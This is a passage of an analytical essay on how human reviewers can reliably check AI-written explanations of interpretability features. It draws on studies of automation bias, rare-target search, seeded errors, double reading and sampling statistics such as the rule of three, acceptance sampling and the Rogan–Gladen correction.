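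Annotators spent 66 to 79 seconds on each excerpt with suggestions and 54 seconds without them, though those who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident, and they passed simple checks of understanding about as often as those who didn't.

The labels had no objectively correct answers, so some annotators may have changed their minds for good reasons. Even so, showing people the suggestions changed how well GPT-4 appeared to perform. When Schroeder and colleagues used the unaided labels as the standard, GPT-4 scored 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With labels from people who had seen its suggestions, it scored 0.79. Four reviewers who can see the explanations as they judge them could overestimate the explainer in the same way. They might also agree with one another more often, which would make their verdicts look more reliable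 than they are.

Experiments on tasks with correct answers show that AI suggestions can cause errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), people sorted images by whether they contained more dark or light cells. On the images that a simulated AI got wrong, people who saw its advice made errors 32% to 35% of the time, compared with 4% for people working alone. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people made decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors who saw it chose wrongly about two-thirds of the time, and paid online participants who saw it did so about three-quarters of the time. A control group without labels did significantly better.

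Such advice can help people. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the AI helped them avoid more errors than it caused. But that assistant was more accurate than unaided people on every requirement they had to check, so agreeing with it was usually wise. A feature reviewer's job is to test the explanation. A reviewer who agreed with all 3,000 explanations would be right 62% of the time by the strict SPAR standard, but would find none of the roughly 1,140 failures.

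### Checking a ready-made answer

Beck, Eckman and colleagues used a task closer to feature review in *Bias in the Loop* (2025). They showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that supposedly came from an AI system. Participants judged whether each figure was correct, using the table and written rules on the same screen. No group worked without the suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much harm they did, but it does show which errors people missed.

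They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they had to understand the rules to see. Feature reviewers might likewise notice an explanation that names the wrong letters but approve one that misstates what a concept covers.

Half the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, as would be expected if they had applied a stricter criterion. Their accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others). Reviewers who had to write a better explanation each time they flagged one would probably also flag fewer, both wrong and right. Since a missed error can do more harm than a false alarm, the team may prefer to let reviewers flag an explanation with a single button.

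Beck and colleagues also made the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong. This did not measurably change how people judged the other seven, perhaps because three examples are too few to build or destroy trust. People's existing attitudes mattered more, and those sceptical of AI caught more of the errors. A bonus for the most accurate participants had no clear effect.

### Computer cues when targets are rare

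Computer-aided detection marks suspicious areas on a medical image. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, trained students to look for cancers in 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained one. Of these 100, the computer marked the cancer correctly on 60, marked the wrong place on 20 and left 20 unmarked. Students missed the fewest cancers when the mark was correct and the most when there was no mark, even though they knew the marks could fail. A high score could do similar harm in feature review if reviewers took the lack of a warning to mean that the explanation was sound.

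Wrong suggestions can also mislead experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to categories with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps include the benefit of correct suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones, so they overstate the harm.

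In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without the marks and only 23% with them. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times, but each group had only 30 readings.

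Most of these cues were marks on an image that drew the eye to one spot, whereas an explanation is text beside the evidence. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the mark with a written message beside the mammogram and found that changing the message affected how well people detected cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* also raises the concern that fluent, confident language may make people more likely to follow AI advice, but none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

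### Why people check less

Some people check less on purpose. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. The interviewees said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the system. Several knowingly accepted unimportant work without a close look. Others noticed only after something had gone wrong that they had stopped evaluating what they approved.

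It can make sense for reviewers to deliberately spend less effort on some features. Someone who spends little time on the exact boundaries of "so far" is probably using the hours well. But a feature's importance isn't obvious from its page. An explanation such as "customer complaints" looks routine, and a reviewer who has already judged the page unimportant may never reach the weak passage that shows otherwise.

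The same researchers then watched 36 programmers work with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic tests didn't catch. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Most had made some check beyond the compulsory tests, but often a generic one, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task. Reading ten strong passages that all fit the explanation may be the equivalent for a feature reviewer, because it feels like checking but can't reveal the fault.

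Obvious failures seemed to make the programmers more careful, though not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct piece of code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the same pattern held for reviewers who were looking only for factual errors, catching one error would do little to help them catch the next, because on average about 24 sound explanations would come between the two.

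Raising the stakes might not help either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more to lose took longer over their decisions but tended to defer more to incorrect AI advice. Telling reviewers that safety depends on their work could therefore make them read more slowly without making them judge more independently.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI also erodes the skills people need to oversee it. They rely on earlier research and present no new experiment. Over 25 hours of review, losing skill is probably less of a danger than forming a habit of approving.

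### What the page shows first

Reading an AI summary alongside customer reviews closely resembles reading an explanation alongside its passages. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people four Amazon products, each with an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews. Some people saw the summary first and others saw the reviews first. The summary and reviews sometimes conflicted. Whichever came first anchored people's opinions. Reviews could still shift opinions people had formed from the summary, but the summary had much less influence on people who had already read the reviews.

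People rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated how much the summary had swayed them. A team would therefore learn very little by asking feature reviewers whether the explanation influenced them. The experiment gives some reason to put the passages above the explanation, although it measured opinions of products, which can't be right or wrong.

The order of the passages also matters, because the weak ones that could refute an explanation are harder to judge. After ten strong passages about buffers, a reviewer will be inclined to dismiss a weak one containing "Buffy" as noise.

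Hiding the explanation wouldn't prevent anchoring by itself. The explainer got "buffer" from the strongest passages, and a reviewer who reads those passages first will probably come up with the same idea and be anchored by it. Mixing some weak passages in near the top should help, provided the page still shows how strong each activation is. No experiment seems to have tested this with features.

### Should the explanation and score wait?

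Kunar's second experiment supports delaying the computer's marks until the reviewer has judged the image. Twenty students either saw the marks with the mammogram or judged the image first, saw the marks and then judged again. They missed fewer cancers when the marks came second, particularly when the marks were wrong, and raised no more false alarms. Making the marks optional worked less well. In the first experiment, students who could choose whether to see the marks looked at them on only 34% of trials. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks were always shown, although their false alarm rate was lower, at 17% compared with 30%.

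Examining a case before seeing the AI's opinion doesn't fully protect reviewers from the AI's errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays before they saw the AI's opinion. Incorrect feedback still lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, and by 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by about 13 in both cases. People may also look less carefully the first time if they know they will get help afterwards. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which readers covered less of an image on their first look when they expected computer marks to follow.

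Unlike a radiologist, who can look for cancer without the computer, a feature reviewer can't judge an explanation before seeing it. To form an independent view first, the reviewer would have to read the passages, briefly note what the feature seems to respond to, and then compare that note with the explanation. This could also lead to more false alarms, because some patterns, such as the paraphrases of "missing" in *DECODE*, are hard to spot without a hint.

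We can't estimate from these experiments how much time it would take to delay showing the explanation for a feature, but we can calculate how much would be acceptable. Suppose that seeing the explanation first raises a reviewer's criterion from 0 to 0.5, with a d′ of 2, so that hits fall from 84% to 69%. If the delay removed the whole shift, it could add about 26 seconds to each page before the team found fewer errors in its 100 hours. At that point, the reviewers would cover about 2,470 explanations instead of 3,000. Twenty-six seconds is enough to write a short note, but not to interpret a feature from scratch, which took 12.5 minutes in the image study. The calculation leaves out the time to recheck the extra false alarms.

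Reviewers don't need the score to reach a verdict, so a team can hide it from them and still use it to choose which explanations they read. Showing it may still help, because *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that displaying the AI's confidence helped people follow correct advice and resist incorrect advice. That benefit depends on whether the scores predict errors well. Until a team knows that they do, it should probably reveal them only after the reviewer's first verdict and record any change of mind.

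The four reviewers could test the delay on their own work by randomly choosing which pages open with the explanation and which with the passages. With 1,500 pages of each kind, they could again detect a difference of about four percentage points in the flag rate. More flags wouldn't prove better judgement, so the test would also need some explanations already known to be sound or wrong. The page timings would show whether the delay stayed within 26 seconds.

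## What keeps reviewers accurate over many sessions?

Each of the four reviewers has 25 hours of judgements to make, and a better page layout won't stop them from tiring, losing interest or growing reluctant to flag. Researchers have tried several remedies, mostly on people who search images. Many of the remedies that increase hits also increase false alarms, and most take time that reviewers could spend judging more explanations.

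### Breaks and session limits

A break should help if reviewers miss errors because they are tired or bored, but the evidence is mixed. A half-hour break helped Mackworth's observers, while 10-minute breaks didn't improve airport screeners' performance.

Breaks are even less likely to help when people miss targets because targets are rare. *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, by Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips, describes a 2007 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe's group had people make 1,700 searches for rare targets. The searchers reported feeling less alert as they went on, but an objective test showed no decline in alertness. In Kunar's own experiments, people searched 1,000 mammograms with a break after every 200. Those working alone still missed a larger share of cancers when cancers were rare.

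Resting for 10 minutes after every 20 minutes of review would use a third of the team's 100 hours and cut its reviews from 3,000 to 2,000. Suppose that without breaks the hit rate would fall from 84% to 80% during a session, as the mammography results suggest, and average 82%. Even if breaks kept the rate at 84%, the team would find fewer errors overall if it rested for more than about a minute and a half per hour. Reviewers still need longer breaks than that for their own comfort. Sessions of about 40 minutes would be a reasonable start, since airport screeners found it hard to continue after an average of 39 minutes, but no study appears to have tested a limit for feature review.

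### Bursts of frequent targets

Peltier and Becker (2017) report in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* that in 2007 Wolfe's group tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, and only one worked. Forcing people to answer more slowly didn't help, nor did having two people search together.

Other accounts of the same experiments are a little more favourable. Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips report that paired searchers missed slightly fewer targets. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, report that adding common targets helped if they were in the same category as the rare ones. People found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently, but frequent water bottles didn't help them find a rare gun.

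Bursts of frequent targets were the remedy that clearly worked. People searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images, in which half the images contained a target and people learned whether each answer was right. With these bursts, people missed no more targets at 2% prevalence than at 50%. They also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same. Chen and Howe cite two later studies, of cytologists and newly trained baggage screeners, in which bursts also raised d′.

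Bursts seem to work by making people expect targets, so they need less evidence to report one. The effect fades over a few dozen images, which is why Wolfe's group needed ten bursts. At the same ratio, bursts would use about 860 of the four reviewers' 3,000 reviews. That would be a waste if the team is looking for imprecise explanations, which are already common, but it might be worth the time in a search for dangerous omissions.

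### Seeded errors

A team can scatter known targets through the work instead of grouping them into bursts. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. They had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. About half the students also had a burst of 50 displays halfway through. The others had 50 "probes" scattered throughout, each containing a T and ending with feedback. Both methods raised hits by a similar amount, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

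In a later experiment with eye tracking, probes raised the hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6%. People looked first at letters that resembled the target they had seen most often in the probes. They didn't search more thoroughly, since they looked at about 17 of the 24 letters when no target was present, with or without probes.

Probes seem to help people find only the kind of target the probes contain. When people searched for either a T or an O and every probe contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other. Reviewers who keep catching seeded explanations that are too broad may therefore get no better at noticing dangerous omissions.

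Probes also worked without feedback, which suggests that people mainly respond to how common targets seem. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because someone who misses a probe won't otherwise know that it contained a target. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, feedback after every answer made people more reluctant to report rare targets. Feedback on probes likely has a different effect because it makes targets seem common, whereas feedback on ordinary items keeps reminding people that targets are rare.

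Becker's participants made too few false alarms for the researchers to calculate d′. Chen and Howe's second experiment is more like feature review in this respect, because the targets were easy to confuse with the background. It compared using planted targets with using a second reader, at the same workload. Under the standard method, two people searched each simulated mammogram and a third settled disagreements. Under the alternative, one person searched each image and spent the time saved on images with planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%.

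The planted targets increased hits, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. d′ was about the same under both methods. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. The experiment had only 14 initial searchers, so it could have missed a modest difference in d′.

Accepting more false alarms to catch more errors could still suit feature review, where false alarms do less harm. If 1% of explanations are wrong and seeded errors bring the criterion of a reviewer who is reluctant to flag errors back from 0.5 to 0, the reviewer would catch about 1.5 more wrong explanations per 1,000, but rechecking would take three more hours. The extra time is worthwhile only if missing a wrong explanation would be serious.

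Airports have the most experience with planted targets, because many countries require them to use fake threats. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the practice, and screeners said it made the job more engaging. The performance data are secret, so outsiders can't easily tell which settings work best. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) warns that some fakes look unrealistic, which could make them less useful. Seeded explanations could have the same problem if, for example, a person wrote them in a noticeably different style from the explainer's.

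### Building seeded errors for feature review

No published study appears to have planted errors in feature review, so this method is a proposal. The team would plant errors by altering explanations that experts have carefully confirmed. The table uses features from earlier examples.

| Alteration | Sound explanation | Seeded error | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap with a similar feature | Words that begin with "sta", except "state" | The word "state" | No passage has "state" as its active word |
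| Broaden | "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | The word "stop" | Passages where "stop" appears but the feature is inactive |
| Narrow | "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | "Stop" after "don't" | Passages with "won't stop" |
| Describe only the strongest activations | Buffers and zones, but also "buff" and "Buffy" | Things that separate or protect | Weak passages, such as the one with "Buffy" |

When a team seeds a review with deliberately altered explanations, someone must confirm that each one fails the team's standard and that the page contains the evidence against it. For example, a reviewer can't catch an explanation that has been made too broad if the page shows only passages where the feature is active. The explainer should reword the altered explanations and some sound ones in the same way, so that style doesn't give the errors away. The sound ones also let the team measure false alarms.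 After the review, the team must restore the original explanations.

To track accuracy within sessions, each reviewer could work 25 one-hour sessions of 30 reviews, with one seeded error at a random place in each third of the session. That makes 75 seeded errors per reviewer. All four can review the same 75, provided each error appears early for some reviewers and late for others. Otherwise a few hard errors near the end could look like fatigue. The results for one reviewer might look like this:

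| Part of session | Seeded errors shown | Flagged | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 25 | 21 | 84% | 65% to 94% |
| Middle third | 25 | 19 | 76% | 57% to 89% |
| Last third | 25 | 15 | 60% | 41% to 77% |

Even this fall of 24 percentage points is barely large enough to distinguish from chance. By combining all four reviewers' results, the team could detect a fall of about 11 points, but not the four-point fall that the mammography results suggest. Seeded errors can reveal a sharp drop in attention but probably not a slow decline.

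They would take up 300 of the 3,000 reviews, or 10 hours. Preparing them would take another 16 hours if experts needed 12.5 minutes to confirm each original explanation, which is how long people took to interpret a feature in the image study.

### Feedback and rewards

Telling people they miss too many targets can reduce their misses, but it can also increase their false alarms. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), 60 people examined 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. After each block of images, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers but they were missing about 40%, regardless of their actual results. This group missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback, but raised more false alarms, and d′ did not reliably differ. People who read that they were doing slightly better than average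 performed much like those without feedback. When the researchers gave false figures for both misses and false alarms in a second experiment, misses didn't fall and false alarms still rose.

A team shouldn't lie to reviewers about their performance, because they would stop trusting its feedback if they found out. Seeding errors would let the team report true hit rates instead. However, the experiment gives little reason to expect that being told their hit rate is high would make reviewers more careful.

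The same researchers found that signing a pledge to do one's best reduced the low-prevalence effect in a letter search but not in a mammogram task. Explaining the medical importance of the mammogram task did reduce misses. Telling reviewers why their work matters takes little effort, but the pledge results suggest that what motivates people in one task may not motivate them in another, so a team shouldn't rely on such explanations.

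Rewards can shift attention towards rare targets. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, had people look for three possible targets and earn points towards a lottery. When rarer targets earned more points, people found them faster and missed fewer than when all targets earned the same. Rarity still had a stronger effect than reward, and earlier studies disagree about whether rewards help at all. Rewards are also harder to use in feature review, because the team can reward only errors it can verify. Paying for every flag would encourage false alarms. If the team paid only for seeded errors, reviewers would have a reason to hunt for those.

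### A second independent reader

If two reviewers each miss 30% of wrong explanations and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If they miss exactly the same explanations, the second reviewer catches nothing new. If some wrong explanations always get past both reviewers and they independently miss some of the others, with each still missing 30% overall, both will miss between 9% and 30%.

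| Wrong explanations that both always miss | Missed by both in total |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 30% | 30% |

Experiments in which the same person sees a display twice give some idea of how often misses repeat. In one condition of *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024), people missed 41% of targets the first time and 36% the second. They missed 20% both times, compared with 15% if the misses had been independent. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, give a formula for the share of targets, d, that a person would miss every time:

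d = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / (1 − P₁ − P₂ + P₁₂)

P₁ and P₂ are the two miss rates, and P₁₂ is the share missed both times. With these averages, d is about 12%. Two people's misses might overlap less than those of one person who looks twice.

People are more likely to miss subtle targets twice. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, participants missed a target on both viewings in 17.8% of displays with one clear and one faint target, but in only 4.8% of displays with two clear targets. Similarly, two feature reviewers might both catch an explanation borrowed from an unrelated feature, but both stop reading before they reach "Buffy".

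In the laboratory, Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips found that pairs who read mammograms in separate rooms missed no cancers in the first, easier experiment. These pairs had a looser combined criterion for reporting cancer, because a flag from either reader counted. Pairs who sat together and agreed on an answer improved their sensitivity instead, meaning they were better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. Reversing the order in which one reader saw the mammograms made no difference, as in the English trial.

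Screening programmes report smaller gains. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a second radiologist raised the share of cancers found from 63.9% to 68.6% and the share of mammograms referred from 1.24% to 1.36%. If the two radiologists had missed cancers independently, they would have found about 87%. Some of the missed cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* reports that, among 28,636 women, double reading found 148 cancers and single reading found 137, but double reading led to 44 more recalls.

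The choice of second reader also matters. In the first of these studies, two specialist breast radiologists among the eight readers found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader caught. A team could look for its own strong second readers by giving reviewers a short batch in which half the explanations are wrong. Among the 141 people Peltier and Becker tested, performance when half the displays contained a target correlated at 0.67 with performance when only 10% did.

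Having a second person read every explanation would halve the number the four reviewers could cover. Under the strict SPAR standard, reviewers with a 30% miss rate would find about 800 wrong explanations if they read 3,000 once, but only about 520 if they read 1,500 twice, even if misses were independent. If each reader also flagged 16% of sound explanations, the pair would flag up to 29% of them, and settling their disagreements would take about 16 more hours. A second reader makes more sense for a short list of features where a miss would have serious consequences than for finding as many errors as possible in a random sample.

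### Predicting activations instead of approving explanations

A reviewer can approve an explanation after hardly reading the page. To prevent this, the team could show the explanation with unmarked passages, ask the reviewer to predict which ones activate the feature, and then reveal the answers. Paulo and colleagues gave this test, called detection, to a language model. If half the passages activate the feature, the reviewer never has to search for something rare. Each page also gives the team an accuracy score, though a low score could mean either a bad explanation or a careless reviewer.

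The nearest evidence comes from a visual search experiment that Becker and colleagues describe. The low-prevalence effect disappeared when researchers asked people to choose the item most like the target instead of asking whether a target was present. It returned when another team had people make that choice and then answer yes or no to whether the chosen item was a target. Feature reviewers might become similarly reluctant to flag if they had to give a verdict after their predictions, so the team running the review should calculate the verdict from the predictions.

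The number of passages affects how well this works. Suppose reviewers predict 90% of passages correctly when the explanation is sound and 70% when it is wrong. With ten passages, a rule that flags any explanation with seven or fewer correct predictions would flag 62% of the wrong explanations and 7% of the sound ones. With 20 passages and a threshold of 16 or fewer, it would flag 89% of the wrong ones and 13% of the sound ones. Reviewers who judged 20 passages in two minutes would have six seconds for each, compared with three seconds if they judged 40. The real accuracy rates are unknown, and reviewers could need much more time.

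The passages must include weak activations and inactive passages that seem to fit the explanation. A reviewer who saw only strong activations and unrelated text would predict every passage correctly from the buffer explanation, and the team would accept that explanation. If a weak passage showed the model about to mislead a user, a reviewer with the explanation "customer complaints" would probably predict that the feature was inactive. The page would then show that the feature was active, and the reviewer would know which passage to investigate.

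## How many explanations must be sampled to judge a whole dictionary?

The four reviewers will read only 0.3% of the dictionary, however carefully they work. A random sample of that size can give a good estimate of how many explanations are wrong if errors are fairly common, but it can't show that a dictionary is free of rare errors.

### Why the size of the dictionary hardly matters

Suppose a team reviews n explanations at random and finds that a share p̂ of them are wrong. Leaving reviewers' own mistakes aside for now, the 95% interval for the whole dictionary is roughly

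p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This formula doesn't include the size of the dictionary, N. A more exact version multiplies the margin by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), but that factor is close to 1 unless the team reviews a large part of the dictionary. The table shows the margin, in percentage points, when 38% of explanations are wrong.

| Reviews | 16,384 features | 1,000,000 features | 33.5 million features |
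|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.4 | ±13.5 | ±13.5 |
| 300 | ±5.4 | ±5.5 | ±5.5 |
| 3,000 | ±1.6 | ±1.7 | ±1.7 |

With 3,000 reviews, the four reviewers could narrow the SPAR estimate from 26–52% to about 36–40%. To halve that margin, they would need four times as many reviews, which would take 400 hours.

### When reviewers find no errors

The formula fails if the sample contains no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. The team can instead work out how high the error rate would have to be to make an error-free sample unlikely. If a share p of explanations are wrong, the chance of drawing n correct ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

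In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting operations with no deaths or complications. The rule works for samples of more than 30.

If the reviewers find no wrong explanations in 3,000, the upper limit is 0.1%. The dictionary could still contain 1,000 wrong explanations, and a dictionary with that many would produce a clean sample about one time in 20. If the reviewers find one wrong explanation, the limit rises to about 0.16%, or 1,600 explanations.

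A sample in which reviewers found no errors also means little if they could have overlooked some. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about drug trials, where readers should ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before being reassured by a count of zero.

### Acceptance sampling

A team may care less about the exact error rate than about whether a set of explanations is good enough to use. Factories use acceptance sampling to make this kind of decision about batches of parts, called lots. An inspector checks n items from a lot and accepts the lot if no more than c are defective. *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, works through a plan with n = 52 and c = 3.

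To apply this plan, the four reviewers could divide the dictionary into 50 lots of 20,000 explanations and check 52 from each for factual errors. That would take 2,600 reviews. If 4% of a lot is wrong, the chance of finding exactly d errors is

[52! / (d!(52 − d)!)] × 0.04ᵈ × 0.96⁵²⁻ᵈ

This gives probabilities of 12% for no errors, 26% for one, 28% for two and 19% for three, so the team would accept about 85% of such lots. The table lists the results for other error rates.

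| Share of the lot that is wrong | Chance of accepting it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% |
| 3% | 93% |
| 6% | 62% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 12% | 12% |

The plan usually rejects very bad lots but can't reliably distinguish a lot with 3% errors from one with 6%. It would also be useless under the strict SPAR standard, because it would reject practically every lot if 38% of explanations failed.

In NIST's version, inspectors check every item in a rejected lot and replace the defective ones. This keeps the average share of defective items leaving inspection at or below 3.7%, whatever the quality of the incoming lots. The four reviewers can't offer that guarantee, since checking one rejected lot of 20,000 explanations would take them 667 hours. They could instead have a better explainer rewrite the explanations in that lot and then sample it again.

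The international standard for such plans, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), sets sample sizes according to the highest average percentage of defects that the buyer considers acceptable. Inspection becomes stricter when quality falls and lighter when it stays good. ISO intends the standard for a continuing series of lots from one producer and one process, so it would be a better fit for a laboratory that explains layer after layer with the same explainer than for a team with a single dictionary.

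### Dividing the sample among groups

If some kinds of explanation are wrong more often than others, the team can get a more precise estimate by sampling each kind separately. This is stratified sampling. A simple version gives each group a share of the reviews equal to its share of the dictionary. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, also gives more reviews to groups whose error rates are harder to estimate. It sets the number of reviews for group h in proportion to

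W_h √(p_h(1 − p_h))

where W_h is the group's share of the dictionary and p_h is its error rate. The square root is largest when half the group is wrong and falls towards zero when nearly everything is sound or nearly everything is wrong. The team doesn't know p_h in advance, but can estimate it from a small pilot sample.

Suppose 4% of the million explanations contain factual errors, and a quick automatic check flags 50,000 suspect explanations, half of which contain errors. Then about 1.6% of the other 950,000 also contain errors.

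| Sampling method | Suspect explanations reviewed | Others reviewed | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | About 150 | About 2,850 | ±0.70 |
| Stratified, proportional | 150 | 2,850 | ±0.59 |
| Stratified, Neyman | 523 | 2,477 | ±0.51 |

With Neyman allocation, 3,000 reviews give about the same precision as 5,600 chosen by simple random sampling. The gain would usually be smaller under the strict standard, because √(p(1 − p)) hardly changes as the error rate p goes from 30% to 70%.

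The team must weight each group's error rate by the group's share of the dictionary. Here, 5% of the explanations have an error rate of 50% and 95% have one of 1.6%, which averages to 4%. If the team just counted errors in the Neyman sample, it would get 10%. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) similarly warns that showing raters extra inputs that strongly activate a neuron biases the results unless researchers correct for how they chose the inputs.

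The same idea can reduce the work of judging a single explanation. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated how well an explanation matched a neuron's activity across a whole set of images. Having people label every image would have cost about $600 per explanation, so the researchers favoured images where the neuron's activity and a model's guess about the concept suggested that a label would be most informative. They then corrected the estimate for this uneven sampling and reached similar accuracy with about one-thirtieth as many labelled images. They also gave every image some chance of selection, because the correction cannot account for images that could never be sampled.

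### Should every feature count equally?

Some features are active far more often than others, so a dictionary's error rate per feature can differ widely from its error rate per activation. Suppose 20% of explanations are wrong in the more active half of the dictionary and 56% in the less active half. The error rate per feature is then 38%. But if the more active half accounts for 98% of all activations, the explanation is wrong for only about 21% of activations.

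The equal count suits someone who browses the dictionary at random. Someone who reads the explanations of the features active on a piece of text will mostly see common features, so the weighted figure better reflects what they read. The team could estimate it directly by repeatedly picking a random activation from a large body of text and reviewing that feature's explanation.

A sample chosen this way would contain only about 60 of the less active features in 3,000 reviews, so the margin for their error rate would be about 13 percentage points. It would also be poorly suited to finding dangerous features that are active only in unusual situations. A team that cares about both figures can stratify the sample by how often features are active and report each group separately.

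Many evaluations leave out rare features. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained autoencoders on medical text and scored explanations for at most 1,000 features, each with at least 250 examples in 49 million tokens. A minimum number of examples is reasonable because an explainer needs examples to work from, but the scores don't cover features below the cut-off.

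Rare features aren't always worse than common ones. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied a model that predicts protein structure. It first compared features from a high-frequency band and found that almost none were clearly interpretable. It then sampled 50 features from each of three lower bands. Of the 141 usable features, 61 beat chance on a test of interpretability.

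Leaving features out can make an estimate for the whole dictionary very inaccurate. Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of the features they examined in the million-feature dictionaries. If an evaluation of explanations excluded the same share and found 10% of the rest wrong, the error rate for all the features could be from 2% to 81%.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

So far these calculations have assumed that reviewers are always right. To allow for their misses and false alarms, let p be the true error rate, Se the hit rate and Sp the share of sound explanations that reviewers pass. As *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* sets out for medical tests, the expected share of flags is

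p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

If reviewers have a 70% hit rate and no false alarms, they flag only 0.7p of the explanations, where p is the true error rate. Finding no errors in a sample of 3,000 therefore limits p to 0.1%/0.7, or 0.14%, which allows about 1,400 wrong explanations instead of 1,000.

False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. A reviewer who flags 84% of wrong explanations and 16% of sound ones would flag 42% of the dictionary when 38% is wrong. When only 4% is wrong, the same reviewer would flag 19%, nearly five times the true rate. Under the acceptance plan described above, this reviewer would reject more than 99% of lots with 4% errors, while an accurate reviewer would accept 85% of them.

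If the team knows Se and Sp, it can solve for the true rate:

p = (share flagged + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) apply it to HIV tests on 225 pregnant participants in East Africa. Twelve (5.3%) tested positive, but the corrected estimate was 2.4%. Its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could have been zero or several times the estimate. Most of the uncertainty came from the share of people without HIV who test negative, which an earlier study had measured in only 32 people.

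Feature reviewers would have the same problem when errors are rare. Suppose the team uses 300 reviews for seeded errors and 300 for explanations known to be sound, which leaves 2,400 for the random sample. If 4% of the dictionary is wrong and reviewers have the 84% detection rate and 16% false-alarm rate above, the corrected estimate has a margin of about ±6.3 points. Most of that margin comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate.

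*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that dividing the known examples unevenly can narrow the interval. The paper studies language models as judges, but the same mathematics applies to people. Here, the best division of the 600 known examples would be about 24 sound explanations for every seeded error, which would still leave a margin of ±4.9 points.

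Rechecking every flag and counting only the confirmed errors would be better. With 300 reviews set aside for seeded errors, the team could review about 2,270 random explanations and recheck its flags within the 100 hours. If the rechecks removed every false alarm and no real errors, the margin would fall to about ±0.9 points.

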